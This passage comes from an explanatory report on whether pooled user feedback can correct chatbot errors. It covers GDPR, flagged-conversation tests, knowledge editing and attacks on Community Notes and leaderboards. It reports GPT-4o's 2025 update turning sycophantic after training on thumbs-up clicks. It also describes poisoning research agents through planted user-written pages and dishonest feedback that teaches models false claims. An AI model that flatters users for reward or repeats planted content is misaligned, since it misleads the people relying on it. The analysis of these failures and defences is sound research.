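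Anthropic trains on consumer chats if the user allows it, and may also use chats that it has flagged for safety review. It doesn't use incognito chats to improve Claude. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* explains that when a user clicks thumbs-up or thumbs-down, the company stores the whole conversation for up to five years. It removes the link to the user's ID before using the feedback and doesn't combine it with the user's other chats. These steps meaningfully limit what the company does, but Pham and colleagues showed that the text alone may be enough to restore the link.

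These policies may discourage people from reporting errors. The midwife would have to share her whole conversation to flag one sentence about a drug. She would reveal much less if a button let her select the sentence, edit it and see who would read it.

### Consent and anonymity in European law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers personal data but not anonymous data. In July 2026 the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), a body of EU regulators, published draft guidance on where the boundary lies, *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation*. It opened the draft to public consultation until 30 October (Inside Privacy, 2026).

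The draft proposes treating data as anonymous if nobody can isolate one person's record, link the data to information about the same person elsewhere, or infer something specific about an individual. Data that fail any of these three tests need further analysis. A large count of people who received the wrong Arizona deadline should pass easily. A full chat would often fail, because it is a detailed record that few other people could have produced.

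Whether a shared chat is anonymous can depend on who reads it. A chat with the names removed may be anonymous to a volunteer but not to the company that holds the account. For public releases, the draft cites a case in which the EU's top court considered what investigative journalists, not just average readers, could work out from a press release. By the same reasoning, anyone who publishes donated chats should probably assume that some readers will use AI agents like the ones Lermen and colleagues tested.

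A company must tell users about these readers even if it removes names first. In another case, *EDPS v SRB*, the court held that when an organisation collects people's data, it must tell them who will receive it, even if the recipients can't identify anyone. A chatbot company that planned to send extracts to volunteer raters would have to tell users so when it collected their conversations.

Consent is one of several legal grounds for using personal data under the GDPR. It must be informed, specific and freely given, and people must be able to withdraw it. If a user withdraws consent, a company can delete their report from its database, but it can hardly retrieve the copies others have made of a published collection. A user also can't consent on behalf of the friend, patient or ex-husband they wrote about.

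### When the false statement is about a person

The GDPR requires companies to keep personal data accurate and gives people the right to have false data about them corrected. This provides a way to correct one kind of error without crowdsourcing, but applying it to chatbots has proved difficult.

Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian, found that ChatGPT described him as having murdered two of his children and received a 21-year prison sentence. The crime was invented, but the answer used his full name and some real details of his life. The privacy organisation noyb filed a complaint on his behalf in March 2025. noyb's *AI hallucinations* also describes an earlier complaint about a public figure's date of birth, in which OpenAI argued that it couldn't correct the data.

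Regulators have not settled how far the duty goes. Jansen, in *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals*, argues that such a statement's status as personal data depends on whether it appears factual or fictional. Ireland's regulator now has Holmen's case. Italy's regulator fined OpenAI €15 million for several GDPR violations, but a court in Rome annulled the decision in March 2026, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe*.

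Crowd correction would have worked poorly for Holmen. He knew the statement was false, so he didn't need raters to tell him. A threshold of 20 reports would probably have hidden the error, since few other people were likely to ask about him. A panel of strangers would also have had to read the false claim that he had killed someone before they could approve a note correcting it.

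## Can pooled user feedback correct an AI model?

Holmen knew what was wrong with ChatGPT's answer about him, but a user's knowledge helps nobody else unless the company acts on it. A company can use feedback in three ways. It can save flagged conversations and test whether its next model makes the same mistakes. It can turn clicks and complaints into a reward signal, so that training makes similar answers less likely. Or it can check what users report and store the corrections, so that the model can consult them when it answers.

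Suppose a retired election clerk in Tucson asks a chatbot about mail ballots, gets the old Arizona deadline and reports the mistake. Her report could help the voter in Phoenix by any of these routes, but only a stored correction would pass on what she knows.

### Flagged conversations as a test

OpenAI tests new models on conversations that users of its older models flagged for factual errors. It removes identifying details, has the new model answer the same prompts and measures how often the answers are wrong. OpenAI used this method to measure a 37.3% reduction in inaccurate claims for GPT-5.5 Instant in May 2026.

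The clerk's conversation would become one item in such a test. If a new model failed that item and others like it, developers might improve how the model searches for election rules. The voter in Phoenix would benefit only after developers made that improvement and released the improved model.

OpenAI has published similar results for other models in *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026), the *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) and *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026):

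| 2026 | New model | Compared with | Result on flagged conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | GPT-5.3 Instant | Earlier models | 22.5% fewer false claims with web search, 9.6% fewer without |
| April | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.4 | Claims 23% more likely to be correct, 3% fewer answers with an error |
| May | GPT-5.5 Instant | GPT-5.3 Instant | 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims |
| August | GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-5.5 Instant | Error rates roughly 30% lower |
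| August | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.5 Instant | Error rates roughly 60% lower |

The models clearly improved on this kind of conversation. But the percentages can't be multiplied, because OpenAI may have changed the conversations or the grading between tests.

The two April figures differ so much because GPT-5.5 makes more claims per answer than GPT-5.4 did. Suppose 5% of a model's claims are wrong, independently of each other. An answer with ten claims has a 40% chance of containing at least one error. If the error rate per claim falls by 23% but the answer grows to 13 claims, the chance is still 40%. GPT-5.5 Instant, by contrast, writes more concise answers than its predecessor, so if OpenAI counted the number of false claims rather than their share of all claims, some of the 37.3% reduction may come from the model making fewer claims.

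An AI model with web access graded the August test, so it may have missed errors that also appeared on the websites it consulted. The test also contains only errors that somebody noticed, so a model could score perfectly and still give voters the old deadline.

### Did the flags cause the improvement?

None of these figures shows that users' flags made the models more accurate. OpenAI changed many things between models, and it describes GPT-5.5 Instant as generally smarter and better at deciding when to search the web. The company hasn't published results for an otherwise identical model developed without the flags.

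The gains on other questions also suggest a general improvement, because the flagged conversations should have improved most if developers had mainly fixed what users reported. GPT-5.5 Instant made 52.5% fewer false claims than its predecessor on difficult questions about medicine, law and finance, a larger reduction than on the flagged conversations. In August, GPT-5.6 Sol's error rate fell by about 60% on flagged conversations, high-stakes questions and ordinary conversations with many factual claims.

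The way the test is built may also favour newer models. Suppose two models each get 10% of questions wrong, and their mistakes are independent. On a test made up only of questions the older model got wrong, that model fails every item and the newer one fails 10%. The newer model looks far more accurate even though the two are equally good. OpenAI's flagged conversations came from "prior models", and the size of this effect depends on how many came from the model used for comparison.

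For the first GPT-5.6 models, OpenAI also measured whether the new model repeated the exact error a user had flagged. GPT-5.6 Sol did so significantly less often than GPT-5.5, although it made only slightly fewer errors overall. This is the closest published evidence that a particular report might change what a later user reads, but the same result would appear if the new model simply made different mistakes.

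OpenAI could test whether users' flags help correct its models by hiding a random half of the flagged conversations from everyone who works on the next model. If that model repeated fewer errors from the visible half than from the hidden half, the flags would have helped.

### What a thumbs-down contributes to training

Flags can also affect training directly, through the reward signal. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that ChatGPT's reward combines several signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it.

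If the clerk clicks thumbs-down, her click becomes a tiny part of one of these signals. The click doesn't show that the deadline was wrong, since she might equally have disliked the tone. Training might make the model a little less likely to answer in that general way, but it can't teach the model about HB 2785 from a click that contains no information about the bill.

The result also depends on how much weight the developers give to each signal. With one main signal and one based on clicks, the total reward could be

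$$R = (1-w)\,R_{\text{main}} + w\,R_{\text{clicks}}$$

where *w* is the weight of the clicks. Take a user who believes something false. Suppose an answer that corrects them scores 0.6 on the main signal and 0.5 on clicks, while an answer that agrees with them scores 0.4 and 0.9. The correction earns more reward as long as *w* is below one third. Above that, training favours agreement, even though the main signal still prefers the correction.

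### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Something like this seems to have happened to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. OpenAI released an update on 24 and 25 April 2025, when about 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. The update made the model noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI also changed how the model used memory and gave it fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial separately. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the clicks probably made the sycophancy worse because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. OpenAI hasn't shown how much of the increase in sycophancy came from the clicks.

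The checks before release mostly looked good. In A/B tests, which compare the behaviour of a small group of users given the new model with that of other users, people seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy at that stage and released the update because users had responded well.

The A/B tests were poorly suited to catching this problem because they measured clicks, preferences between answers and usage, which overlapped with the kind of data used in the new reward. If users click thumbs-up on flattery, a model trained on their clicks will flatter them, and they will then click thumbs-up on the new model's answers. A useful check would have needed a different kind of information, such as whether the answers were true.

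By Sunday, 27 April, OpenAI had noticed a problem. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version the next day, which took about 24 hours. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It has since added sycophancy tests to its release process and reported that it had reduced sycophancy in GPT-5.

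OpenAI still uses feedback to improve its models, and says GPT-5.3 Instant directly reflects what users said about tone, relevance and conversational flow. Users can judge those things well, because an answer that seems preachy to them is preachy for their purposes, but they can mistake a false answer for a true one.

### Why more clicks don't remove a shared preference

It might seem that with millions of users, the errors in their feedback would cancel out. Some of them do. Write user *i*'s rating of an answer as

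$$r_i = q + b + e_i$$

where *q* is how accurate the answer is, *b* is how much extra users in general like it for other reasons, and *e<sub>i</sub>* is that user's own random error. With *n* independent ratings, the random part of the average shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of *n*. A hundred times as many ratings make it ten times smaller. But *b* is the same for everyone, so the average settles on *q* + *b* however many people rate.

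Suppose 60% of users would give a thumbs-up to an answer that corrects them, and 70% to one that wrongly agrees with them. With ten ratings of each answer, the false one gets more thumbs-ups about 60% of the time. That rises to about 92% with 100 ratings of each, and to practically 100% with 1,000. More ratings therefore make the company more certain of the wrong conclusion, as Condorcet's theorem predicts when most judges are mistaken.

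A company can try to estimate *b* and subtract it. For example, it could have experts check a sample of answers, then measure how far users' ratings differ from the experts' verdicts. But then the information about accuracy comes from the experts, and the ratings add little.

### Few clicks and noisy replies

Users also rarely click to give feedback. Chang, Gomez and colleagues therefore looked for signals that people give without meaning to (*Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, 2026). They had 59 Mechanical Turk workers ask an AI model 1,336 questions, recorded their mouse movements, and used webcams to track where they looked in the answers. A model using only the answers' text predicted the workers' preferences with 55% accuracy. Adding the mouse and eye data raised this to 64%.

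Such signals are plentiful, but they show what a reader liked, and relying on that is what went wrong with GPT-4o. A voter who believes the old deadline has no reason to look at it differently from a correct one. Webcam tracking is also far more intrusive than a feedback button.

What users type next may be more informative. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) studied WildChat and a second collection, LMSYS, from a website where people compare chatbots. In a small sample of conversations, they labelled every message that responded to the quality of the previous answer. In WildChat, 30 of 34 users gave such feedback in their second message. Few praised the answer. Most feedback asked for clarification, rephrased the request or pointed out a mistake, sometimes saying how to fix it.

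Only some of this feedback could help a fact-checker. A message such as "no, it's five calendar days" contains a checkable claim, but a request to label the axis of a graph, which also counts as feedback, does not. GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model from 2024, found only 36% of the messages that the researchers had labelled as feedback, and 39% of the messages it picked out were not feedback. Current models would probably do better.

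Praise can also mislead. In LMSYS, many of the prompts that led to praise were attempts to make the model break its safety rules, and users praised it when it complied. A company that rewarded every praised answer would encourage the model to break those rules.

Liu and colleagues then used the feedback to train two small models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B. They first rewarded answers that users had praised and penalised those that users had complained about. On WildBench, a test with long and complex requests, Vicuna's score fell from 26.0 to 21.3 with the LMSYS feedback and to 24.3 with the WildChat feedback. Mistral's score barely changed with the LMSYS feedback and rose considerably with the WildChat feedback.

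The researchers also used the content of the complaints. They had GPT-4o-mini write new answers to the questions that had led to complaints, sometimes showing it the complaint and sometimes not, and trained the small models on these answers. Including the complaint helped in three of four comparisons on a test with short questions but hurt in all four on WildBench. The researchers suggest that learning to guess what users meant may have made the models worse at following instructions that were already clear.

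Both tests used another AI model to grade general quality, so the study doesn't show whether factual errors became rarer. It does show that training a model on complaints from real conversations doesn't necessarily improve it.

### Rewarding approval from people who disagree

Rewarding AI models for answers that please people with opposing views would reduce the reward for flattery. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (Li, De and colleagues, 2025), whose authors include members of X's team, proposes this for AI programs that write notes and calls it reinforcement learning from community feedback.

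A reward model would learn from past ratings to predict how different kinds of contributors would rate a new note. Software would combine these predictions into an estimate of the note's intercept, the quality score in the bridging formula. That estimate would be the AI writer's reward, so training would make it more likely to produce notes that both camps approve of.

Suppose eight in ten raters belong to one camp. In that camp, 90% approve of a slanted note and 70% approve of a balanced one. In the other camp, 20% approve of the slanted note and 70% approve of the balanced one. A reward based on total approval would score the slanted note higher, by 76% to 70%. In the simplified bridging formula used earlier, the intercept is the midpoint between the two camps' approval rates, so the balanced note would score higher, by 70% to 55%.

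This could also reduce sycophancy in chats if a company showed answers to people other than the user who asked. An answer that confirms someone's false belief about vaccines pleases that person, but strangers who don't share the belief have no reason to rate it highly. The company would need users' consent, or it could write artificial conversations for raters to judge.

But bridging can approve a false note that convinces both camps, and training AI writers on this reward could lead them to produce more such notes. Li and colleagues call this risk "helpfulness hacking". They expect it to grow as models get better at assembling evidence for almost any claim, which would make errors harder for raters to spot.

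The paper also warns that an AI writer trained only for the highest predicted score would probably settle on a bland, inoffensive style. It adds that human writers might lose interest and that AI writers could produce more notes than raters can handle. The researchers suggest also rewarding new styles and approaches to keep the notes varied. They also suggest having one AI model attack a note and another defend it, so that raters can find errors by judging the arguments instead of researching the note themselves. This would bring in evidence from outside the ratings, but both models might rely on the same outdated page.

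X has since used this kind of data, on what people found helpful in past notes, to give a version of Grok extra training. Its AI writer uses this version, called CN Grok. According to *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, 29% of the ratings that contributors gave to the AI writer's notes went to notes that became visible, compared with 17% for X's top writers. But the system also chooses promising posts and discards weak drafts, so we can't tell from this figure how much the extra training helped.

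### Written suggestions on AI drafts

Contributors can convey little about what is wrong with a note by rating it, but a written suggestion can include the correct fact. In February 2026 X introduced Collaborative Notes, which lets contributors send suggestions to an AI writer. When an experienced note writer flags a post, Grok drafts a note. Contributors rate the draft and can suggest changes, and Grok decides whether to write a new version. The process ends once a note has gone two weeks without changes.

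In *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes*, De, Slaughter and colleagues (2026) analysed all 19,146 note versions written by early May, covering 10,600 posts. Of the roughly 10,000 suggestions they classified, about 40% challenged a claim, 21% discussed whether the post needed a note and 16% asked for more context. Nearly half of the suggestions contained nothing verifiable.

Grok adopted 38% of the suggestions that criticised a source and 31% of those about wording, but only about 1% of those that expressed a moral or personal opinion. The clerk's suggestion, with its link to the statute, would be of the kind most likely to be adopted.

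The final versions scored higher with raters than the first drafts, and notes with more revisions improved more. Suggestions that challenged the draft's main claim came with some of the largest gains, about 0.085. On the same scale, a note needed a score of 0.40 to appear in X's original system. Suggestions from strongly partisan raters came with smaller gains.

These results are encouraging, but they may overstate the effect of the suggestions. Grok replaces badly rated notes more readily, and a note that scored low partly by bad luck will tend to score higher next time however it is revised. The later versions were also rated by different people, since only about 41% of those who rated a first draft returned to rate the second. The scores measure approval, so nobody knows whether the revised notes were more accurate.

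Only 1.8% of the collaborative notes became visible to the public, compared with 14.1% of notes written by AI alone and 9.0% of those written by people alone. Half of the collaborative notes had five raters or fewer across all their versions. One reason may be that they tend to cover neglected posts, as 76.5% of the posts had no other proposed note.

### Editing a fact inside the model

Once the clerk's correction has passed a check, the company could try to put it into the model directly. A model stores what it has learned in billions of numbers called weights. Knowledge editing changes a few of these weights, or adds new ones, so that the model answers differently on one point without being retrained from scratch.

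After a good edit, the model gives the new deadline when someone asks the exact question used for the edit. It also does so when someone words the question differently, and its answers on other subjects stay as they were. Researchers call these three properties reliability, generalisation and locality.

Many methods manage this for one fact, but a company correcting its users' reports would need thousands of edits. *MEMOIR* (2025) compares five methods after 7,000 edits, made one after another to the open model LLaMA-3. A score of 1 is perfect:

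| Method | Where the edits go | Reliability | Generalisation | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | Existing weights | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| AlphaEdit | Existing weights | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| WISE | Separate memory | 0.59 | 0.57 | 1.00 |
| GRACE | Separate memory | 1.00 | 0.31 | 1.00 |
| MEMOIR | Separate memory | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.99 |

With MEMIT and AlphaEdit, the model lost the edits and also stopped giving its old answers to unrelated questions, as their locality scores of zero show. GRACE kept the edits almost perfectly but usually failed to apply them when the question was reworded, which is the claim-matching problem again. MEMOIR did best overall, though its own developers ran the test. After 15,000 edits, its reliability had fallen to 0.87 and its generalisation to 0.78, so more than a fifth of reworded questions would still get the wrong answer.

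Small tests can hide such failures. *Beyond Memorization* (2025) tested edits to medical facts and found that AlphaEdit still worked moderately well after 100 edits, while LoRA, another common method, had close to zero accuracy after 50 to 100.

*Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (2026) offers an explanation for these collapses. A model represents the text it processes as long lists of numbers, and some patterns in these lists normally vary very little. A small edit can be large compared with that variation, so it disturbs the model more than its size suggests. Further edits add to the disturbance and change which patterns are fragile, until the model's representations become unstable.

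Repeated edits can also do less dramatic damage. The studies reviewed in *KLOD* (2026) found that they can make a model forget earlier edits and get worse at reasoning and answering questions. *KLOD* traces part of this to small changes in the probabilities of words that the edit was not meant to affect. Each change may be harmless, but they can add up over many edits.

Facts close to the edited one are especially hard to get right because some should change and others shouldn't. After an edit to Arizona's deadline, the model should also say that a voter who calls on Monday, November 9, is too late, but it should still say that voters had five business days in 2022. MEMOIR's locality test uses unrelated questions, so a high score wouldn't rule out mistakes about Arizona's other voting rules.

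*Beyond the Covariance Trap* (2026) deals with making several edits about the same subject, as a company would need to do if it corrected many of one state's rules. Its method, RoSE, had an overall score of 67.3% after 20 consecutive edits to a Llama model but 59.2% after 40 edits, fewer than one per US state. On a Qwen model, it scored 64.9% after 40 edits, better than the other methods tested.

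Newer methods may do much better. *More Edits, More Stable* (2026) finds that several successful methods normalise each edit, putting it on the same scale as the others. Early edits can then make later ones more stable instead of less. *EngramEdit* (2026) stores edits in a memory that the model uses only for certain inputs, and limits how much it changes the parts of that memory that unrelated questions are likely to use. Edits remained effective through 5,000 changes, including when questions were reworded, and the model kept most of its unrelated knowledge.

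So the collapse of older methods doesn't prove that editing can't work at scale. But even small side effects matter in a product with over a billion users. MEMOIR's locality score after 15,000 edits was 0.98. If editing unintentionally changed 2% of ordinary answers, that would be 24 million a week out of the 1.2 billion in the earlier illustration, though many of those changes might be harmless.

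### Keeping corrections outside the model

A company can store approved corrections as text instead of changing the model. When a user asks about ballot signatures, software searches the corrections and adds any that match to the text the model reads before it answers. The voter in Phoenix could then get the right deadline minutes after somebody approved the clerk's correction, and the answer could link to the statute.

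Adding a thousand notes to such a store leaves the model's weights unchanged, so it can't damage the information they encode about other subjects. The notes can still interfere with each other if the software retrieves the wrong one. The store also needs good claim matching, and the model has to follow the note it receives. The experiment with PolitiFact's summaries suggests that models usually follow relevant notes.

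Stored text is also easier to change than weights. If legislators extend Arizona's temporary rule, an editor can change the note's expiry date. If the company had edited the weights instead, it would have to edit them again, and the second edit might not fully replace the first. Anyone with access to the store can also read each note and see who approved it, while a reader can't learn anything about voting rules from a list of changed weights.

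For checkable public facts, this makes a store of corrections the most promising of the three uses of feedback. It needs only one person who knows the answer and enough others to confirm it, while a reward signal needs many clicks and still doesn't include the correct answer. Flagged conversations would still be useful for testing whether the store works, for example by asking the clerk's question again every week.

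The speed of this route is also a danger, because a false note about the deadline would reach voters as quickly as a true one. The company would have to check the clerk's report before adding it, even if she was sure it was right.

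## How could such a system be manipulated, and what defences exist?

The clerk in Tucson was right about the deadline, but a campaign worker who wanted fewer of the other party's mail ballots counted could report the correct answer as a mistake, and sound just as sure. Anyone with a stake in what chatbots tell people has a reason to interfere with corrections, and could do so at any of the four jobs:

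| Job | What someone could do | Who is best placed to do it |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing an error | Report true answers as false, or keep some claims from being checked | Political groups, or the company that picks the claims |
| Writing a correction | Plant a misleading source, or write most of the notes | Businesses and governments, or the platform |
| Agreeing on it | Coordinate ratings | Political groups, businesses and governments |
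| Delivering it | Withhold a correction, or change the rules for showing it | The platform's owner, or a government that can give the owner orders |

Contributors with a stake in a topic may still write honest notes. Indicator tied the most active Community Notes account to Web3 Antivirus, a security start-up that automatically posts notes on cryptocurrency scams. Such notes can suit the company's business and still be accurate.

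Evidence of government involvement is thin. Alice, a security company, examined 2,018 posts promoting Pravda, a network of propaganda sites linked to the Russian state. It found notes on 156 of them and says that 12% of these notes, or about 19, supported the propaganda. That count doesn't show who wrote the notes.

### Five accounts in a British election

The best-documented case of coordinated rating comes from the 2024 UK general election. Indicator found five accounts on X that worked together to remove notes from posts by the Conservative Party's accounts and candidates, including Rishi Sunak, then prime minister. They voted against 97% of the corrective notes on those posts. They also wrote notes saying that no correction was needed, sometimes in identical words. Across 84 posts, an unusually high share of visible notes disappeared.

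It is hard to say how many of those notes would have survived without the five accounts. Notes on political posts disappear more often than other notes, and ordinary Conservative supporters may have voted the same way as the group. Some of the group's objections were correct. Nobody knows who organised the accounts or whether they belonged to five people or one.

Five accounts can plausibly make a difference, though, because few of a note's ratings come from its opponents. Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs found a share of 8%. At that rate, a note with 50 ratings has about four from opponents, and five more would more than double that number. Because bridging gives a small camp influence, it also makes that camp worth infiltrating.

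### How few ratings it takes

Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, ran X's published algorithm on simulated ratings, so they knew which notes were actually helpful. Some of the 10,750 simulated raters voted down every helpful note that favoured one side. When these raters made up about 20% of the total, the algorithm published almost none of the targeted notes, while notes favouring the other side were unaffected. If the honest raters were polarised or mostly rated notes from one side, as few as 5% could be enough to suppress the targeted notes.

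Five per cent of the raters in X's data would be about 58,000 accounts, but the simulated attackers were spread across all the notes. A group that concentrates on a few dozen posts, as the British accounts did, needs far fewer members.

*Gaming Consensus* tested the opposite attack, getting a poor note published. The software infers people's viewpoints only from their past ratings, so one group could build up accounts that appear to belong to opposing camps. In simulations on real X data, fewer than ten ratings from such accounts could push up to 10.7% of the notes with below-median scores over the threshold, but none of the notes that raters had already clearly rejected.

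This study covers only the core formula, not X's other safeguards, and four of its seven authors work on Community Notes at X. The researchers also found a flaw that sometimes lets a "not helpful" rating raise a note's score, because the software treats the rating as evidence of the note's slant instead of its quality.

A group can probably block a note more easily than promote one, because it only has to break the agreement in one camp. In a chatbot, blocking a correction would leave an existing error in place, while promoting a false one could replace a correct answer.

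### When the platform writes the notes

In September 2026, six accounts wrote more than 90% of all AI notes on X and 55% of all notes that became visible. DiResta (2026) and two Indicator journalists reported in *Briefing* that X runs all six. Indicator had earlier described the people behind the AI accounts as hobbyists and researchers. X's public data showed what each account had written but not who operated it. X's role became known only when its engineers published a paper and their code.

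According to *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, X's AI writer uses only the interface that is open to everyone, and its notes face the same quotas and raters. But DiResta points out that X can use Grok and search its own posts for free, while outsiders have to pay. X's accounts are also the first to write a note on 90% of the posts that another AI account writes about. About 9% of their notes succeed, roughly the same as for other leading AI writers, so X seems to dominate through volume more than quality.

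Raters can approve only notes that somebody has written. A platform that writes most of the notes could leave errors that suit its owner uncorrected, and volunteers who had come to rely on its AI might not write the missing notes. None of this shows that X has slanted the notes.

So far, the people rating corrections look like a bigger obstacle than those writing them. *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (DiResta, 2026) reports that Elon Musk helped spread a false rumour about the Los Angeles mayoral race, and that both AI accounts and people wrote corrections that failed.

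A chatbot company would have more control over fact-checking than X does. It alone would see the conversations, and it would probably draft the corrections, recruit the raters and deliver the result. Outsiders can find false posts on X that have no note, but they couldn't find uncorrected errors in private chats.

### Votes on chatbot answers

Many people already rate AI answers on ranking sites such as LMArena, formerly Chatbot Arena. A visitor asks a question, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. A high rank can bring a developer customers and funding, so developers have a motive to cheat.

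These sites usually turn votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model. It gives the probability that people prefer model *A* to model *B* as

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{\xi_A}}{e^{\xi_A} + e^{\xi_B}}$$

where *ξ<sub>A</sub>* and *ξ<sub>B</sub>* are the two models' scores. The software looks for the scores that best fit all the votes together. A vote between two other models can therefore change *A*'s rank, for example by lowering a rival's score.

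Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *Leaderboard Hacking*, used about 100,000 real votes to measure how manipulation affected the rankings of 55 models. Dishonest votes equal to about 10% of the total raised some models by as many as 20 places, and less than 2% was enough to raise a model by two or three. Voters could also favour a model by asking questions that suited it, and developers could help it by entering extra competitors. Together, these methods raised a model by as many as 45 places.

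Other studies found that even fewer votes can change rankings. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) reports that adding hundreds of votes to about 1.7 million was enough to improve a model's rank. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (2025) reports that removing 0.003% of the votes can change which models lead. This sensitivity doesn't depend on cheating and suggests that the top models' scores are often very close. A note just below the publication threshold is similarly easy to push above it.

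These were all experiments on stored votes. In *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025), Chatbot Arena's developers said they knew of no real attempts. In the paper's simulation, moving the fifth-placed model to first took 3,127 dishonest votes, but the attacker had to ask about 206,000 questions because the model appeared in only a few of the comparisons. Requiring a login and limiting how often each person can ask would make such an attack slow and easy to notice.

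### Planted sources and dishonest feedback

Someone who can mislead the page that everybody consults doesn't need any votes. The fake Wedgewood polls misled chatbots in this way.

*Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, 2026) is a study of AI agents that run many searches and write a report with sources. The agents often used the same few public pages, such as a Reddit thread, for differently worded questions on a topic. The researchers simulated adding a short promotional text to one of these pages, without changing the real page. When the search returned the altered text, 38% to 51% of the reports mentioned what it promoted.

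The filters tested did not reliably catch the planted text. Ignoring all user-written pages stopped the planted text but made the reports worse. It would also exclude Wikipedia, including the true corrections that volunteers make there.

A related problem for AI note writers is that state and local government websites often block automated visitors, as DiResta found when she built a note writer for the 2026 midterms. Her program then has to wait for a journalist or fact-checker to publish the official information elsewhere. Until then, a planted page competes with fewer sources.

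Attackers could also target the model's training. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) used a limited amount of dishonest feedback to make small open models repeat false claims. This was a laboratory test, and commercial developers may have safeguards that the researchers couldn't examine.

### Judging raters by their record

A common defence is to ignore raters who have often disagreed with the eventual verdicts, as X's original filter did. In simulations by Truong and colleagues, this filter removed most bad raters when there were few of them, but it failed once about 12% of raters consistently voted down good notes, even without coordinating. Their votes had by then changed the verdicts, so their records no longer showed frequent disagreement. Giving reliable raters extra weight, as in quality-sensitive matrix factorization, has a similar weakness.

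A company could avoid this circularity by mixing in claims that its staff have already checked, such as a deadline they have read in the statute. Raters who got these wrong would lose influence even if most other raters agreed with them. This would catch careless raters and crude attackers, but not someone who answers honestly on everything except the one claim they care about.

### Choosing who rates what

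Admission rules make fake accounts more expensive. X requires a phone number from a trusted carrier, and *Gaming Consensus* estimates that this costs about $3 a month per account. Ten accounts would cost only about $30 a month. Stricter rules would raise the price but also keep out honest people, such as those with only a prepaid phone.

Random assignment is a stronger defence because it stops attackers from choosing which notes to target. X now computes a second score for each note, using only ratings that it asked contributors to give. If this differs too much from the score based on all the ratings, the note isn't shown. If X asked 1% of accounts about any one note, an attacker would need about 1,000 accounts, costing about $3,000, to have ten of them asked. A government or a drug company could easily afford that, but 1,000 accounts that keep voting together are much easier to spot than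 ten.

A system for chats would have to assign claims to raters, since nobody comes across other people's conversations, so it could assign every rating at random. Suppose an attacker controls 100 of 100,000 volunteers and the software picks ten at random for each claim. There is about a 1% chance that the ten include any of the attacker's volunteers. If there were only 500 volunteers in total, the same 100 would fill at least half of the ten places about 3% of the time. Random assignment works best with a large pool of volunteers, which a chatbot company may struggle to recruit.

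X also limits the influence of its most active raters. It recalculates each note's score without the most active 0.1% of raters, and if the score is then too low, it holds the note back for more ratings. But a strict cap on activity could exclude the most useful contributors. On Cofacts, one account wrote nearly half of all the replies and would be the first to reach a cap.

### Experts and public records

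A company could require a qualified person to approve any correction that could injure someone if it were wrong. A pharmacist who checks every change to a drug dose could stop a false note even if a thousand fake accounts had approved it. The pharmacist should also check requests to withdraw a correction, since a manufacturer might want a warning about its product removed. Expert review is slow and expensive, so it would have to be limited to claims that could do serious harm. The experts would also need to declare who pays them.

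Public data and code let outsiders look for attacks. In simulations by Truong and colleagues, the share of targeted notes that were published fell from about 20% to about 1%, a drop that would be visible in public records. However, it is hard to know which notes belong to the targeted group, because the algorithm's estimates of a note's slant can be inaccurate. The researchers therefore call for an independent way to classify notes.

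Attackers can also learn how the system behaves from the data X publishes. X delays the ratings by 48 hours, which only prevents attackers from following a note's score in real time. Keeping the data secret would slow them down, but the public would then have to rely on the owner's word. In February 2025, Musk said that Community Notes were "being gamed" (Indicator, 2025). Without the records, nobody else can tell whether an owner who says this has found an attack or just dislikes some of the notes.

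A chatbot company could publish each claim, its correction, the sources and the ratings without publishing any conversation. For claims about a user's own circumstances, it would need to apply the privacy thresholds discussed earlier, so outsiders would see less of the corrections that are hardest to check.

### One person or many accounts?

Raters have good reasons to stay anonymous, since approving a correction to a governing party's claim might expose them to harassment or trouble at work. X therefore gives its contributors pseudonyms, but these also conceal whether five accounts belong to five people or one. A company that collected passport details could detect duplicate accounts, but it would then hold a list of who had approved which political corrections. Hackers could steal that list, or a government could demand it.

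Anonymous credentials ease this conflict. An organisation such as a bank or a public office checks each person's identity once, then signs a secret number stored on that person's phone without seeing the number. When the person joins the rating system, the phone proves that it holds a signed number without revealing which one. It also computes a pseudonym from the secret number and the name of the rating system. The same person always gets the same pseudonym there, so a second account would show up as a duplicate, but nobody can trace the pseudonym back to the identity check.

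This works only if the issuer gives each person one credential. Bridging-based rating also requires a long history from each rater, so raters must keep one pseudonym across all notes. That history could identify someone, as the film ratings that Netflix published did. People could also sell or lend their credentials, and the method doesn't stop real people from conspiring. It would force an attacker to recruit 1,000 people instead of buying 1,000 phone numbers, which would help greatly against fake accounts but not against a well-organised political group.

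### A wrong note and a wrong model

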